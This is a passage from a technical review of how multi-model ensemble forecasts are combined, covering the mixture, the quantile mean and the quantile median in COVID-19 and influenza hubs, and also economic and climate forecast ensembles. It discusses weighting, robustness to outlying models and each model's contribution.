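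The US hub replaced the mean with the median in July 2020, so the ensemble took the middle submitted value at each quantile level. Ray and colleagues say that teams sometimes submitted forecasts far from everyone else's because of software errors, wrong assumptions or unusual data. The European hub, which covered 32 countries, made the same change on 26 July 2021. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, explain that anomalous forecasts had made the mean ensemble's intervals extremely wide.

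An invented example shows how differently the rules respond to such a forecast. Nine models predict deaths with a normal density of mean 100 and standard deviation 10. A tenth, because of a software error, issues a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000.

| Rule (equal weights) | Median | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 101 | 84 to 10,000 |
| Mean of the quantiles | 1,090 | 911 to 1,269 |
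| Median of the quantiles | 100 | 84 to 116 |

The mean of the quantiles is useless here because its whole interval covers values that are unlikely under every model. The mixture has a sensible median but an implausibly high upper limit. Only the median of the quantiles is unaffected by the tenth model, but it would also be unaffected if that model were the only one to correctly predict a new wave. Sherratt and colleagues found that using the median instead of the mean improved the European ensemble more than any choice of weights did.

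### The same influenza forecasts combined in three ways

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares all three rules on FluSight teams' real-time forecasts of weekly hospital admissions in US states and territories, over 53 weeks of the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The weighted interval score (WIS) approximates the CRPS from a set of quantiles, and lower scores are better. The baseline forecast repeats the latest value, with uncertainty based on past weekly changes.

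| Forecast | WIS | Absolute error of the median | Outcomes in 50% interval | Outcomes in 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 31.9 | 47.3 | 40% | 85% |
| Equal-weight mixture | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of the quantiles | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The mixture scored 9% better than the median of the quantiles. Its point forecasts were no more accurate, so almost all of the gain came from its greater width. Many of the component models were overconfident. The 95% intervals of the three most accurate models contained only 70% to 85% of outcomes. The mixture's extra width brought the 95% interval close to its stated coverage but made the 50% interval somewhat too wide.

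The result may depend on the seasons. The mixture gained most of its advantage in 2022–23, when admissions rose unusually early to a high peak. In the milder 2021–22 season, the two quantile rules were more robust. Two of the mixture's component models also clearly outscored it, and a third tied with it.

### An equal-weight mixture in weekly use

The UK Health Security Agency's forecasts are closer to Smith and Shively's ensemble because the agency publishes an equal-weight mixture. Each week it pools simulated draws from its models to forecast daily hospital admissions in England for the next 14 days. By the end of winter 2024–25 it had five models for influenza and six for COVID-19. Staff left a model out in weeks when its predictions looked implausible or they could not fix a fault in it before the deadline, so the weights were equal only among the remaining models.

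Kennedy and colleagues report that the 90% intervals contained close to 90% of outcomes overall, while the 50% intervals often contained more than half. The influenza mixture in the United States was similar, in that its outer interval was about right and its inner one was too wide. Coverage for influenza dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

For influenza, the mixture's average WIS per capita was 58% better than the average for the individual models. For COVID-19, the abstract gives a 2% improvement, but the figures in the results are 4.69 for the mixture and 4.61 for the models (in units of $10^{-7}$), which is 2% worse.

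Under the CRPS, a mixture cannot score worse than the average of its components over the same forecasts. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the models were active in different weeks, so a model that ran only in quiet weeks could have a low average score just because those weeks were easier to forecast. The agency's score also uses only a median and two intervals, so the CRPS identity need not hold exactly for it.

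### Ensembles against single models

Sherratt and colleagues found that the ensemble scored better over the European hub's first year than 83% of the participating models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts. But *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covered ten weeks of live forecasts from 13 teams in late 2020, found that the ensembles did not clearly beat the single models, although they had good coverage.

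FluSight provides the longest recent series. The table shows its median ensemble's rank by WIS among all qualifying models. The ranks for 2021–23 come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The ranks for later seasons come from *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* and include that study's own model, which was run retrospectively.

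| Season | Rank | Outcomes in 50% interval | Outcomes in outer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2nd of 23 | 48% | 86% of 95% |
| 2022–23 | 5th of 18 | 56% | 81% of 95% |
| 2023–24 | 8th of 32 | 50% | 86% of 90% |
| 2024–25 | 20th of 42 | 50% | 76% of 90% |

The ensemble has never been the most accurate forecast, and in 2024–25 it was only just in the top half. Its 50% intervals were well calibrated throughout, but its outer intervals were too narrow in every season. Coverage in some weeks was also much worse than the averages suggest. During the rapid rise of late 2022, the 95% intervals issued one week for the next contained only 29% of outcomes, and the lowest coverage at four weeks ahead was 15%.

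One reason to use an ensemble is that the best model is hard to pick beforehand. MOBS-GLEAM, the most accurate model of 2022–23, had scored slightly worse than the baseline the year before. But a time-series model from Carnegie Mellon University beat the ensemble in both seasons, so the choice was not hopeless.

Weights based on recent performance have had mixed results. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six weighted ensembles on three FluSight seasons. Each used a weighted mean or weighted median of the quantiles, with weights based on performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows the best of the six and its improvement in WIS over the unweighted median.

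| Season | National forecasts | State and territory forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | median, 4 weeks: 3% | median, 2 weeks: 13% |
| 2023–24 | median, 6 weeks: 9% | mean, 6 weeks: 6% |
| 2024–25 | mean, 2 weeks: 20% | median, 2 weeks: 4% |

In each of the six comparisons, some weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but five different methods came first across the six, and forecasters could not have known in advance which would do best. Choosing the wrong one could make the forecasts much worse. For national forecasts in 2022–23, the weighted means had a WIS 2.3 to 3.6 times that of the unweighted median. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the unweighted median may be preferable until one weighting method does better consistently. Their method also needs six weeks of forecasts before it can start, which can be most of the time before the peak in an early season.

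Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reach a similar conclusion from European COVID-19 forecasts for five countries. They formed ensembles from many subsets of the models and found that the largest improvement usually came between two and four members. Choosing the models with the best scores over the past four weeks gave no consistent gain over using them all.

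Becker and colleagues also found no clear benefit from mixing different types of model, such as statistical and mechanistic ones. This does not contradict the CRPS identity, because they mostly took medians, to which the identity does not apply, and because a more varied group may include worse models.

### What the differences between models mean

Past scores are sometimes unavailable, for example when models project what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice of combination rule should then depend on why the models differ. They recommend a mixture when the models represent rival possibilities, and quantile averaging when they are noisy estimates of the same distribution.

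They illustrate this with a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. Four models assume different transmission rates, and two of them also assume that immunity wanes after 26 weeks on average. Without waning, nobody can catch the disease twice, so a year's total cannot exceed 1,000 cases. With waning, the epidemic either dies out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or persists and reaches 1,500 to 2,000.

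The mixture peaks in both of these ranges. The quantile average has its upper peak between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between the two outcomes. Over ten possible truths, the mixture had a better CRPS than the quantile average for 84% of simulated outcomes.

The result was different for the peak, the largest number of cases in one week. The peak comes before immunity has had time to wane, so the models differ mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. In eight of the ten possible truths, the transmission rate matched one model's rate exactly, which favours the mixture, whereas in practice every model may be wrong.

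Howerton and colleagues add that one set of models can contain both kinds of difference, and that a forecaster might then use one rule within groups of similar models and another between groups. With Smith and Shively's regressions, a forecaster could average the quantiles of several fits of the Victorian model that differ only by estimation error, then mix the result with the models for other regions.

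Trimming the mixture is a compromise for handling outlying models. At each value, the forecaster discards the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities and averages the rest. After Howerton and colleagues added a model with an extreme transmission rate, the trimmed mixture beat the ordinary one for 69% of outcomes when forecasting the peak. With five components, however, trimming discards two of the five probabilities at every value, and one of those might come from the only model with relevant information.

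### Borrowing forecasts from other states

McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, build a regional mixture because asking people to forecast influenza in all 50 US states would have been too much work. In the 2023–24 season, people on the forecasting website Metaculus predicted the timing and size of the peak in weekly influenza admissions for ten states, and an algorithm extended their forecasts to the other 40.

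The algorithm first divides each state's admissions by its highest weekly count so far. It then looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, with which the weighted average of the ten states' scaled admissions best reproduces the past admissions of the target state. Finally, it applies the same weights to the human forecasts. If $f_k$ is the density for the peak in state $k$, $c_k$ is that state's highest count and $c_L$ is the target state's, the new density is

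$$z(x)=\frac{1}{c_L}\sum_{k=1}^{10}w_k\,c_k\,f_k\!\left(\frac{c_k\,x}{c_L}\right).$$

Suppose the New Jersey forecast gives New York a weight of 0.7 and Pennsylvania a weight of 0.3, and New Jersey's highest count is 1,600. The New York forecast has a mean of 3,000, which is 75% of that state's highest count of 4,000. The Pennsylvania forecast has a mean of 1,200, which is 60% of its highest count of 2,000. Applying these percentages to New Jersey's highest count gives a mixture with component means of 1,200 and 960 and an overall mean of 1,128.

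The algorithm uses the weights in two incompatible ways. The fitting step models admissions in New Jersey as a weighted average of admissions elsewhere, but the forecasting step averages the densities. If the standard deviations are 400 for New York and 200 for Pennsylvania, each becomes 160 on New Jersey's scale, and the mixture has a standard deviation of 194. A weighted average of independent draws from the two states would have a standard deviation of 122. The mixture may still be the safer choice, because New Jersey will not follow the fitted average exactly.

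McAndrew and colleagues found that forecasts of the peak's timing did not differ significantly in performance between the ten states with human forecasts and the 40 with borrowed ones. Forecasts of the peak's size were significantly worse in the 40 states. Each forecast was measured against the same state's first forecast of the season, so the comparison shows how much the forecasts improved over time, not their absolute accuracy.

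In the electricity ensemble, by contrast, all five components forecast the same price, so combining them doesn't require rescaling a Tasmanian forecast or judging which region's prices resemble Queensland's.

### What each model contributes

A component's own score is a poor guide to its value in an ensemble. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) gives an example from forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts in late 2021. At four weeks ahead, three of the models had weighted interval scores of 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4, where lower is better. The model with the worst score was the most useful of the three to the ensemble, because it forecast too many deaths while almost all the others forecast too few.

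Kim and colleagues measure each model's contribution to the ensemble in two ways. The leave-one-out method compares the ensemble's score with and without the model. The other method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, adds the model to every possible subset of the others and averages the change in score, giving equal total weight to each subset size.

In an invented example, four models forecast 90, a fifth forecasts 130, and the outcome is 100. The table shows each model's squared error and how much it reduces the squared error of the equal-weight mean.

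| Model | Own squared error | Contribution, leave-one-out | Contribution, all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model that forecasts 90 | 100 | −4 | 62 |
| The model that forecasts 130 | 900 | 96 | 71 |

The mean of all five models is 98. Without the fifth, it is 90, so the least accurate model reduces the squared error from 100 to 4. Removing one of the others would give a mean of exactly 100, which is why their leave-one-out contributions are negative. They still have value, since removing all four would leave a forecast of 130. The calculation over all subsets reflects this because it includes small groups in which adding a forecast of 90 greatly reduces the error.

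Kennedy and colleagues used a related method on the English models. For every group of three models, they calculated how including a particular model changed the score. One experimental COVID-19 model worsened the WIS by up to 50% around December. For influenza, the groups with the best balance of scores combined two models whose intervals were probably too wide with a third whose intervals were often narrow.

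Smith and Shively's ensemble has only 31 subsets, so anyone with the five sets of densities could score every subset. This would show, for instance, whether the Tasmanian model improves the average forecast of the New South Wales price. The answer could differ between ordinary evenings and price spikes, so the model's contribution would need to be measured separately for each.

### What the published average shows

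Economic surveys are among the clearest examples of equal-weight mixtures published in real time. In the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, respondents assign probabilities to ranges of US inflation and output growth, and the bank publishes the average probability for each range. The European Central Bank does the same with its own survey. Both banks also release anonymized individual responses, so researchers can measure how much the forecasters disagree or try another combination rule.

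APCC, the climate centre of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, combines seasonal forecasts from 15 centres and institutes in 11 countries. Its single-number forecast is an equal-weight average of their bias-corrected means. For its probability forecasts, APCC weights each model by the square root of its number of runs. A model with 100 runs therefore gets twice the weight of one with 25, whereas pooling all the runs would give it four times as much.

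APCC's probabilistic forecast gives the chances of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal conditions. These three numbers can hide disagreement between the models. Suppose that half of the models, by weight, give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rest give 10%, 30% and 60%. The combined forecast is 35%, 30% and 35%, which is nearly the same as if every model had shown no signal.

| System | Combined forecast | Information about the components |
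|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 hub, CDC figure of August 2021 | median of the quantiles | several teams' intervals, and lines for individual point forecasts |
| FluSight | median of the quantiles | dashboard with every submitted forecast |
| European COVID-19 hub | median of the quantiles | dashboard and downloadable forecasts |
| Philadelphia Fed and European Central Bank surveys | equal-weight average of probabilities | anonymous individual responses |

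The CDC figure shows each model's interval next to the ensemble's, so a reader can see how far apart the models are and how uncertain each forecast is. Point forecasts alone would show only how far apart they are. But a reader can't learn from team names why two forecasts differ. Scenario projections make the reason clearer because each has a label, such as "new variant" or "no new variant". A publisher of the electricity forecasts could similarly label each density with the region whose supply it conditions on.

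There is much less evidence on how people read a published average than on its accuracy. The UK Health Security Agency consulted the users of its forecasts and found no agreement on what mattered most. Some needed local admission numbers to plan beds and staff, while others wanted to know whether the national epidemic was growing. The agency gives them a median, 50% and 90% intervals, and the probabilities that admissions will rise, fall or stay stable, using a 20% change over two weeks as the threshold.

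That consultation established what users want but not how they interpret the probabilities. With five models, a published 60% chance of a rise could mean that every model gives 60%, or that three give 100% and two give 0%. A hospital manager might reasonably wait for another week's data in the first case and prepare for two different outcomes in the second.
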